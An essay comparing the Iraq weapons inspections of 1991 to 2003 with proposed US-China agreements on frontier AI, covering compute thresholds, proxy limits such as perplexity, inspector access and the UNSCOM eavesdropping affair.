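# Lessons from the Iraq weapons inspections for verifying international AI agreements

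## The Iraq inspections and the AI agreements now proposed

From 1991 to 2003, with a gap of almost four years, United Nations inspectors worked to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM, 1991 to 1999) and then the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC, 1999 to 2007) did the chemical, biological and missile work. They had wider powers than earlier international inspectors, and the Iraqi government deceived them for years.

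Researchers and some governments are now discussing international agreements on the most advanced artificial intelligence, mainly between the United States and China. Neither country is likely to restrain its own industry without a way to check the other, and nobody has yet run such a check. The Iraq inspections are one of the best-documented searches for weapons programmes that a state had reasons to hide.

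### From the ceasefire to the invasion

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States expelled its army early the next year. The UN Security Council set the ceasefire terms in Resolution 687, which it passed on 3 April 1991. Iraq had to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, along with the related stocks of agent, components, laboratories and factories. Economic sanctions would stay in place until the Council agreed that Iraq had complied. The Council imposed these terms on a defeated state, but a prospective party to an AI treaty could refuse similar ones.

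UNSCOM had few precedents, since no international system of on-site inspection existed for chemical, biological or missile programmes. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) lists what UNSCOM's staff could draw on: nuclear safeguards inspections, UN investigations of alleged chemical attacks in the Iran-Iraq war, and mock inspections that governments had staged while negotiating a chemical weapons treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear side. In May 1991 Iraq agreed to no-notice inspections of both declared and undeclared sites, meaning that it would learn the target only when the team set out or arrived. Inspectors could also copy records, take samples, conduct interviews and take aerial photographs.

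The first UNSCOM team arrived in June. Iraq's first formal declarations of what it held left out a great deal. That summer Iraqi officials secretly destroyed many weapons and records of them. Iraq disclosed this unilateral destruction in March 1992, and from then on UNSCOM had to account for weapons it had never seen and that no longer existed. Meanwhile, it supervised the destruction of the stocks Iraq did declare and set up cameras at factories that could resume weapons work.

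For four years Iraq denied ever having an offensive biological weapons programme. In July 1995, faced with UNSCOM's evidence, it admitted the programme but denied putting any agent into weapons. The following month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons industries, defected to Jordan. Iraq then withdrew its biological declaration, admitted much more and handed over many documents.

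Relations between Iraq and UNSCOM broke down after 1997, amid disputes over access and allegations that UNSCOM was a cover for spying. Its staff left Iraq on 16 December 1998, just before American and British forces began four days of air strikes, and Iraq did not let them return. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC a year later, but the new inspectors began work in Iraq only in November 2002, when the United States was threatening war. They worked there for less than four months and found no stockpiles, but they still had a list of unresolved issues, meaning gaps in the evidence that showed neither a violation nor compliance. The inspectors withdrew on 18 March 2003, and the invasion began two days later. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that then searched the country, found no stockpiles either.

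### A disarmed state that few believed

Most of Iraq's arsenal was therefore gone long before its supposed existence was used to justify the war. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of much of it, and Iraq secretly destroyed a good part of the rest. UNMOVIC wrote in 2006 that monitoring had "essentially ensured" that banned programmes did not revive while inspectors were in the country. UNMOVIC had an interest in judging inspections favourably, but the Iraq Survey Group, which answered to Washington, found no hidden arsenal to contradict that claim.

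The inspectors nevertheless failed to convince the governments deciding on war. A 2021 article in The Conversation describes a Security Council that was already divided. France and Russia wanted to end the inspections and lift sanctions, while the United States and Britain wanted to keep up the pressure until Iraq proved that it had disarmed for good. Iraq kept impeding inspections, some uncertainty remained, and the American government used that uncertainty in its case for war. It is still debatable whether any inspection result could have changed the decision in Washington. The doubts about Iraq's disarmament had a real basis, though, because Iraq had lied about its biological programme for four years and had destroyed many of the records that might have supported its later, more truthful statements.

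Governments had run into this difficulty before, in the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, recounts the talks in *Proving the Negative* (2026), an essay on AI verification. By his account, the Soviet Union had offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. Each government based its figure on how much doubt it would accept, not on a seismologist's calculation, and the talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban.

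Technical writing on AI agreements often stops short of this point. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce limits on AI chips, acknowledges that it does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and that its analysis ends once a violation is detected. It also describes what a state could achieve by active concealment as highly uncertain. UNSCOM spent most of its existence dealing with concealment and the response to violations. Mutual checking never arose, because Iraq had no right to inspect anyone in return.

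### Why the proposals centre on compute

Current AI models consist mainly of numbers called model weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. During a training run, computer chips process enormous amounts of data and gradually adjust the weights until the model performs well. After training, the weights are a file, and anyone who obtains a copy can move it like any other file and use it with far fewer chips than training required.

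Finished models are therefore hard to search for, and the ideas behind them are even harder. Chips are a better target. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the main reasons: AI chips are expensive and specialised, they come from a concentrated supply chain, and training the most advanced models takes thousands of them. Daley adds that a cluster of that size is an industrial installation with visible power and cooling demands, and that it leaves evidence before the model is complete.

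"Compute" is the usual word for these chips and their processing capacity. Agreements could measure it by the number of arithmetic operations in a training run (often written as FLOP) or by the number of chips in one place. Because chips differ in speed, authors convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. A compute threshold is the amount, in either unit, above which a rule applies.

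Advocates of this approach concede that it has weak points. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability, so a run that stays under the threshold may eventually produce a model that the threshold was meant to prevent. Daley also notes that a model can gain new abilities from extra computation at the moment of use, without a new training run. Training clusters are also dual-use. The same chips can serve a commercial product, permitted research or a military programme, much as a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. UNSCOM's biologists had to work out what Iraq's fermenters were for. Data centres would be easier to find, but inspectors would still have to work out what the chips were being used for.

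### Four things to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides the verification of large-scale AI into four checks. It defines large-scale AI as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, which excludes smaller users. Each check roughly corresponds to something UNSCOM and UNMOVIC had to establish.

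| What an AI inspectorate must establish | Nearest counterpart in Iraq |
|---|---|
| Declared training runs and model outputs came about as the state claims | Iraq made, used and destroyed weapons in the quantities it declared |
| Declared models, data and code have the required properties, such as an acceptable result on a safety test | A declared missile has a range of no more than 150 kilometres |
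| Declared uses account for all the computing done in known data centres | Permitted production accounts for everything a known dual-use factory made |
| Nobody has hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could serve for a violation | Iraq has no undeclared sites, weapons or materials |

Each check is of little use on its own. A flawless record of a declared training run provides little reassurance if a second run took place in a building inspectors didn't know about. Between 1992 and 1994, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of Iraq's large declared stocks of chemical weapons while the government was still denying its biological weapons programme.

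Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways of carrying out the checks, each of which could in principle suffice by itself once fully developed. Three of the six depend on equipment:

- security features inside the chips, which could log what a chip has done;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared use;
- sensors outside the chips that record such things as power consumption, to test whether the declared work adds up to the total.

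The other proposed verification methods depend on people. Whistleblower programmes would give staff a protected way to report violations, and inspectors would interview personnel. National intelligence agencies would share what they learn from human sources and from national technical means (a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing).

These methods are at very different stages of development. The RAND paper, based on a literature review and 18 interviews with experts, predicts that a state could get around the equipment until engineers have made substantial progress on it. Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence need little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work. UNSCOM used similar methods when it interviewed Iraqi scientists, learned from defectors and received intelligence from governments. If states reached an AI agreement in the next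 few years, it would have to rely on the methods inspectors tried in Iraq.

### From advance notice to a halt

The proposed agreements differ in how much they would restrict, and therefore in how much inspectors would need to know. Under the mildest, states would only have to warn each other. Daley examines an agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and neither could conduct such a run undeclared and unmonitored. National law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed technical secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and could request access if the evidence suggested a breach.

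Neither side would have to stop developing anything. Daley offers the scheme as a demanding test case and does not claim that it is ready to implement. He acknowledges that it assumes both governments want fewer surprises. A government that expects its lead in AI to be lasting and decisive has no reason to give its rival notice. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests a smaller first step, in which the two states would exchange the locations of major data centres and information about their most capable internal systems.

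Other proposals would let development continue under conditions. Baker and colleagues give the example of requiring developers to test whether a new model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing the model on a large scale. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit. To verify such rules, inspectors must identify the model, data and code that the developer actually used, as well as establish that a run took place and how large it was. Otherwise, the tests may examine the wrong thing.

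The most restrictive proposal, from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, would halt work toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. Their draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ceiling is low enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. States would also have to move any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities.

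If an H100 sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, a thousand of them would complete a run of 10^24 operations in about a month, while 16 would need about five years. The same 16 chips would complete a run of 10^22 operations in less than three weeks, so the limit on chips protects the upper threshold far better than the lower one.

Better algorithms could still make small training runs dangerous, so the draft also restricts some AI research, with compliance checked partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Resolution 687 likewise covered research and development as well as the weapons themselves. For states that build superintelligence anyway, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists sanctions and, if other methods fail, narrow cyber or military operations against the facilities involved. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist,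 and that advances in AI could weaken the agreement.

Plan A, set out in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), combines openness with a temporary pause. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the plan as a test case, describes the two countries reaching an agreement in 2029, pausing in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restarting in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

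*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises a plan under which each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked. It gives estimates that about 99 per cent of the relevant compute sits in large data centres that states could declare, and that the first verification hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars. These estimates support a proposal, and no inspectorate has tested them. Much depends on the remaining one per cent of compute, and on whether the summary is right that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace.

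### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

Governments have agreed to far less than any of this. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with an exchange due in November, according to the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), and the understanding so far includes nothing that an inspector could count or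 visit.

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation would require common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

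Britain hopes to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office lists four aims in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026): human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends. The independent checks come closest to verification, but they concern whether companies manage their risks. The inspectors in Iraq had a different task, which was to find out whether a government was hiding a programme of its own. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

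Some preparation for verification is happening outside government. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It cited a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

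On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by twelve Chinese and Western authors (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines how the two countries could turn broad goals into concrete claims that each could check, and compares three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. It cautions that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that arrangements acceptable to both sides will need more research and testing, and the involvement of public authorities and industry.

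Daley cites a precedent for specialists working ahead of diplomats. A Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks similar work on AI will have to go much faster.

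## Writing limits that inspectors can measure

Any of these agreements would need to define which activities are allowed, and inspectors would have to tell whether a given activity was one of them. The Security Council banned all chemical and biological weapons activity in Iraq, so that limit was at least easy to state. Missiles were harder, because Iraq could keep and develop ballistic missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres, along with the factories, test stands and engineers they required.

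### The 150-kilometre limit

Restricting range made sense because range determines which cities a missile can reach. It was also easy to tell when a missile far exceeded the 150-kilometre limit. Iraq's imported Scud-B missiles flew about 300 kilometres, and the Al Hussein, its own modified Scud, flew about 600. Closer to the limit, flight tests could not establish whether a missile complied. *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work*, an appendix to UNMOVIC's history of the Iraqi programmes, explains that range depends on the payload, the fuel load and when the engine shuts off. A developer can change all three after the test.

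In 1986 Iraq's engineers set out to extend the Scud-B's range, and about a year later they had doubled it by cutting the payload, adding fuel and modifying the guidance system, as UNMOVIC recounts. The monitoring plan the Council approved in Resolution 715 applied the limit to any delivery system capable of flying more than 150 kilometres, whatever its payload. Iraq therefore could not defend a missile by pointing to its heavy warhead, but inspectors had to estimate how far the missile would fly in a configuration nobody had tested.

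UNSCOM responded by adding limits on things that inspectors could see or measure:

- From 1994, the airframe of a liquid-fuel missile could be no more than 600 millimetres in diameter.
- Also from 1994, Iraq could not convert the SA-2, an imported anti-aircraft missile, for use against targets on the ground.
- From 1997, after inspectors had evaluated the prototype of a missile called the Al Samoud 1, Iraq could not use any SA-2 parts in a surface-to-surface missile.
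- Iraq could not test SA-2 engines that had shut-off valves or modifications for longer flight.

An inspector can check a missile's diameter with a tape measure, and a wider airframe holds more fuel for the same length. The engine rules concerned a scarce part, because Iraq could not build a complete liquid-fuel engine. But it had large numbers of SA-2 missiles, and before 1991 it had flown modified ones as far as 270 kilometres. After Hussein Kamel's defection in 1995, Iraq admitted hiding two SA-2 conversion projects from inspectors in 1992 and 1993.

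### Missile work with and without inspectors

Iraq never formally accepted these extra limits. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq nevertheless produced no missile that broke them until the inspectors left in December 1998. During those years UNSCOM tagged missiles and key machine tools, watched engine and flight tests, ran cameras in the factories and tracked imports.

With the inspectors gone, Iraq developed the Al Samoud 2. The missile was 760 millimetres in diameter, giving it a cross-section about 60 per cent larger than the limit allowed, and it used an SA-2 engine with a shut-off system. Anyone who knew the rules on diameter and engines could see that it broke them, but its range was less clear. Iraq declared test flights of around 150 kilometres, some of them over the range limit. An international panel of experts judged the missile capable of exceeding that limit, and in February 2003 UNMOVIC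 ruled that Resolution 687 prohibited it. UNMOVIC based its ruling on range, which the resolution limited, and not on the diameter and engine rules, which Iraq had never accepted.

By then Iraq had declared 97 of the missiles. Inspectors supervised the destruction of 72 before they withdrew in March, which left 25 missiles and 326 engines.

The contrast between the two periods is good evidence that inspectors restrained Iraq's missile work, though according to the appendix, Iraq's access to foreign parts and its engineers' experience from earlier projects also contributed to the difference. The two hidden SA-2 projects show that having inspectors in the country was not enough. Iraq accepted the monitoring plan only in 1993, and UNSCOM set up its missile monitoring after that. The record therefore suggests that continuous monitoring of known factories and tagged parts works better than occasional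 visits.

### Two kinds of error

A limit on a missile's range restricts the dangerous capability directly, but experts have to judge cases close to the limit, often after the state has built the weapon. Inspectors can check a limit on diameter quickly, but the result is sometimes wrong, because the limit forbids a wide missile that flies 100 kilometres and permits a narrow one that flies 160.

The substitute limits largely did not cover the Al Fatah, a missile Iraq began developing in 1999. It was 500 millimetres across, which put it under the diameter limit, and it burned solid fuel, so the restriction on SA-2 engines did not apply. Its intended range was 145 kilometres, but several of more than 30 test flights went beyond 150 kilometres. UNMOVIC was still waiting for information from Iraq when its inspectors withdrew, and the Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the missile was illegal.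 Solid-fuel missiles were also easier for Iraq to make at home, and restricting a scarce imported part had worked best against designs that needed it.

### Compute as a substitute for capability

The danger of an AI model depends on its capabilities, which are hard to write into a treaty. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that an inspector looking for sarin checks whether a substance is present, whereas an AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. A compute threshold avoids that judgement, because inspectors can estimate the number of operations in a training run from the chips and time involved, even before the model is finished. Like the 600-millimetre airframe limit, however, the threshold is a substitute for measuring the danger itself, and it may cover harmless models while missing dangerous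 ones trained with less compute.

Recent disclosures show that training compute has become loosely connected to capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published data on model training at the American AI company Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A rule that applied only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations would not have covered them.

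In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more, since the statement only covers "most" models. The news is also less damaging to agreements with a much lower threshold. Scher and colleagues propose a ceiling of 10^24 operations, a hundred times lower than 10^26, so a model could use far less than 10^26 and still exceed it.

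Any fixed limit on computation also allows more capable models as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, efficiency would improve 36-fold (6 × 6) in two years, and a ceiling of 10^24 operations would then permit a model that today takes 3.6 × 10^25, about nine times what DeepSeek-R1 took. After roughly two and a half years, a run of 10^22 operations could match today's run of 10^24, and the draft requires no approval or monitoring below 10^22.

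These figures are rough. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) puts overall progress nearer 4.5-fold a year, which gives a drift of about 20-fold in two years. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements work better in large training runs than in small ones. A rate measured on the largest models may therefore overstate the drift in runs near a low threshold. The limits on AI research in Scher and colleagues' draft are also meant to slow the drift. Still, the inspectors in Iraq had no equivalent problem, because the distance to Tehran stayed the same from 1991 to 2003 even as Iraq's engineers improved.

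### Measuring the model instead

One alternative is to limit a property of the model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes perplexity as a common measure for AI developers, who would agree not to go below a certain level until they could understand and monitor their models better. During pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, a language model learns to assign a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a lower value of either means better prediction.

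Pretraining loss tracks ability more closely than a count of operations does, and it reflects the effect of better pretraining methods. But it misses gains from later reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. Three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, Radar Digital reports. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on that index and GPT-4.5 scored 137, even though GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. Differences in test settings make the scores imprecise, but it is fairly clear that ability can rise without better pretraining. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which carries its own safety risks.

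The two measures can also change at different rates. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Measures of what the models can do have not sped up as much, and researchers disagree about why.

Comparing perplexity between developers takes some care. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Anthropic would therefore reach the same limit sooner. A shared test set and a common unit of text could remove much of this difference, but deliberate manipulation is harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity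 as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite measured perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch such a crude trick, but they would need to read training code and data to catch subtler versions. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still support the proposal as a first standard that developers could amend.

### What the remedies cost

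The simplest way to allow for an imperfect measure is to set the limit well below the point of danger. Scher and colleagues do this because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they consider a threshold that is too high much worse than one that is too low. The Iraqi monitoring plan took a milder approach, requiring Iraq to declare every missile system that could hit ground targets more than 50 kilometres away, a third of the permitted range. This let inspectors see projects before they came near the limit.

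A duty to declare places a relatively small burden on a state, but a ban with a low threshold also stops useful work, and Scher and colleagues accept that theirs would forgo some beneficial AI. Such a ban also creates opponents. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the technology investor David Sacks objected to a draft American bill that would regulate models above 10^25 operations, arguing that it would eventually reach much smaller startups. The ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft is ten times lower, and models above it would be banned rather than regulated.

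Negotiators can start with a less restrictive threshold and tighten it periodically. Anthropic supported 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point in Californian law and has proposed 10^25 since June 2026, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. At a sixfold annual gain, a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress. Negotiators would therefore have to revise the threshold almost every year, and each cut would bring more companies and universities under the rule. An agreement could instead schedule the cuts in advance, but the schedule would depend on forecasts of progress that could be wrong.

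Definitions need revision as well as numerical limits. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a gap that further research exposed in the definition behind Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100s. The revised definition also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its computing capacity is below the limit. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of evasion, using a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried.

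MIRI could make this change by editing its draft, because no government had signed it. UNSCOM could tighten its missile rules in 1994 and 1997 without Iraq's formal consent. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each government would probably need the other's agreement, and a government that benefited from a gap would have reason to delay. Scher and colleagues try to keep amendments quick by giving decisions to a small executive council, which would begin with only those two countries as members.

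Expert panels can settle cases that no formula can, as the missile panel did in 2003, but their rulings can come late. Iraq had already produced dozens of Al Samoud 2s when the panel reported, and the Al Fatah case stalled because UNMOVIC needed more information from Iraq itself. An AI panel that had to test a finished model would face a further delay, and someone could have copied the weights by then. It would also be expensive to staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international arms inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

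Using several indicators at once makes it harder to satisfy the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. UNSCOM combined diameter, parts and engine tests with observation of flights, and the second criterion in MIRI's definition works similarly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose audited disclosure of how each AI company divides its compute, followed by a cap on the share that goes to making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid acceleration driven by AI improving AI) by a year. However, an auditor would have to decide which work counts toward the cap, and a single experiment may serve both safety and capability.

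More indicators also require more access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company allocates compute. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessors have. A company can choose evaluators it trusts with that material, but under an international agreement, some of the people asking to see it might work for a rival government.

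## Securing access while protecting the inspected state's secrets

UNSCOM faced the same suspicion. Many of its experts were on loan from governments, including the United States, which wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown. Iraq had nevertheless agreed to let UNSCOM's inspectors go anywhere in the country.

### The terms of May 1991

Resolution 687 did not say what inspectors could do, so UN officials drafted detailed rules and sent them to Baghdad on 6 May 1991. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker 1996), written by a former UNSCOM inspector, reports that Iraq at first rejected the rules as an infringement of its sovereignty. Iraq accepted them on 14 May, after heavy pressure from the Security Council that included an implied threat of renewed military action. The rules let UNSCOM and the IAEA inspect without notice, conduct interviews and overflights, take samples,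 keep documents and install remote monitoring equipment, and Iraq had no right to refuse any of this.

Iraq had little choice about accepting inspections, because it had just lost a war that the coalition could resume and it was under sanctions. But its government still controlled the roads, gates and guards, and did not want the inspectors to succeed.

### What the standoffs cost

On 24 September 1991, an IAEA team in a Baghdad building found papers and microfilm on the design of a nuclear weapon. Iraqi soldiers held the inspectors in the car park and told them they could go if they left the documents behind. Iraq gave in after four days. The inspectors had kept the documents, so they apparently lost little evidence in the standoff.

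The next long standoff did more harm. On 5 July 1992 UNSCOM asked to enter the Agriculture Ministry, following a tip that it held records of the missile programme. Iraq refused for 17 days and let the inspectors in only when the Security Council threatened military action. By then, if a search found no records, nobody could tell whether the tip had been wrong or Iraq had removed them.

In March 1996 Iraq kept a team of inspectors out of an Irrigation Ministry building for 18 hours. The inspectors camped outside and photographed everyone who came and went, until Iraq let some of them search the building. They found a burning incinerator inside. UNSCOM's deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, admitted that if there had been incriminating documents, Iraq had probably destroyed them.

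How much a delay harmed an inspection depended on what Iraq was hiding. In June 1991 it moved its calutrons, giant electromagnets for enriching uranium, on flatbed trucks while inspectors waited outside a barracks. American satellites helped UNSCOM find the trucks again, and the inspectors chased them while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Several thousand AI chips would also be hard to move quickly. Logs and model weights are more like the ministry documents, but an operator can erase them faster than paper can be burned.

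Iraq also weakened the inspectors' rights without openly denying them. It demanded 15 hours' notice of helicopter flights, supposedly so that its air defences could stand down. Officials videotaped interviews, which discouraged plant workers from talking. Iraqi agents bugged hotel rooms and offices, and one agent became the interpreter for UNSCOM's chairman. Many surprise inspections after 1992 found nothing, which Tucker blames partly on this surveillance. Another likely reason is that Iraq had already destroyed much of what the inspectors were looking for.

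Iraq later contested the terms of access. In June 1996 it declared five military bases off limits on national security grounds, then gave way after talks. In February 1998 it again promised "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" in the *Iraq-UN Memorandum of Understanding* (Acronym Institute, 1998), but it banned inspections less than six months later.

### The eavesdropping operation

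By 1995 UNSCOM wanted to know how Iraq kept moving material out of inspectors' reach. Scott Ritter, an inspector and former American marine, proposed listening to the radio traffic of the security forces responsible. Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* reproduces a *Washington Post* report of 8 January 1999 in which American and UN officials describe what followed.

Rolf Ekeus, then UNSCOM's chairman, approved the interception of Iraqi communications in 1996. Inspectors carried commercial scanners and recorders into Iraq, then delivered the recordings by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. The intercepted messages included warnings to weapons facilities that inspectors were coming, and orders to hide material. Decoding took too long for the inspectors to catch anyone hiding material, but they learned how Iraq organised its concealment.

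The forces that hid weapons material also guarded Saddam Hussein, and they used the same encrypted frequencies for both. Ekeus said he told members of the Security Council in early 1997 that tracking weapons could also yield information on Saddam's movements. In *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999), Ritter said his team threw away anything about Saddam's personal safety. UNSCOM could not make the governments that decoded the recordings do the same, or even count on them to share the results. In a September 1996 memo quoted in Gellman's *UNSCOM colluded with US*, Ekeus complained to the CIA's director that UNSCOM had received no data from its three missions that year.

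In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and installed automated equipment that relayed the signals to the National Security Agency. American officials said the portable scanners had put inspectors in danger. Ritter said the United States had forced out Britain and Israel to get sole control. From then on, American officials decided which intercepts were relevant to disarmament and showed only those to Duelfer and the new chairman, Richard Butler. UNSCOM's staff grew so suspicious that American officials arranged for them to inspect the raw material at the National Security Agency's headquarters.

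### The reports of 1999 and the replies

The story broke on 6 January 1999, three weeks after the American and British air strikes. Gellman reported in the *Washington Post* that confidants of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan said he had convincing evidence that inspectors had helped American efforts to undermine the Iraqi government. Lynch described the eavesdropping in detail in the *Boston Globe*. Annan's spokesman replied the same day that the UN had "only rumours" and no evidence of any kind, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999).

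Butler was more emphatic, telling reporters, "Are we spies? Absolutely not!", as quoted in RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). He said he had never approved help for any government's own purposes and denied having handed the operation to the Americans. Ekeus insisted UN inspectors had run it in his time.

Two days after the first reports, American officials confirmed the interception and acknowledged keeping material that could help destabilise Saddam. They called the material a bonus from work within UNSCOM's mandate and said it had been of little value.

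In another report, on 2 March, the *Washington Post* said that American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office, and had used them since 1996 to intercept Iraqi military communications. Springer explains in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that this operation had nothing to do with banned weapons and that UNSCOM did not know about it. Annan, Butler and Ekeus denied knowing about it, while the White House and State Department declined to comment directly.

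The press accounts relied heavily on anonymous officials, and Vest and Madsen (1999) complained that the accounts barely agreed on which agencies had taken part or how. The radio interception is well established, because Washington admitted it. The evidence for the hidden antennas is weaker, though the report cited American officials. It is unclear how much the spying helped to choose targets for the December air strikes. Lynch could establish only that the strikes hit several organisations UNSCOM had been watching. The Intercept wrote in 2015 that the US Air Force had later confirmed using UNSCOM data for targeting, including at sites unconnected with banned weapons.

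### The damage to UNSCOM

According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, Butler announced on 4 February that he would not seek another term, though he had faced criticism in the Security Council before the spying reports. In late March a UN review panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. Russia wanted UNSCOM abolished, and the Council replaced it in December.

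Spying was only one reason UNSCOM lost the Security Council's backing. The Council's members had been arguing about Iraq for years, Iraq had stopped inspections five months before the reports of spying, and the air strikes had deepened the split. In the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Iraq A New Approach* (2002), Joseph Cirincione nevertheless concludes that UNSCOM lost the Council's support because of its closeness to Washington and its reported part in espionage. In the same collection, Ekeus calls the misuse of UNSCOM clumsy and says it gained the perpetrator nothing valuable. He still thought inspectors needed foreign intelligence.

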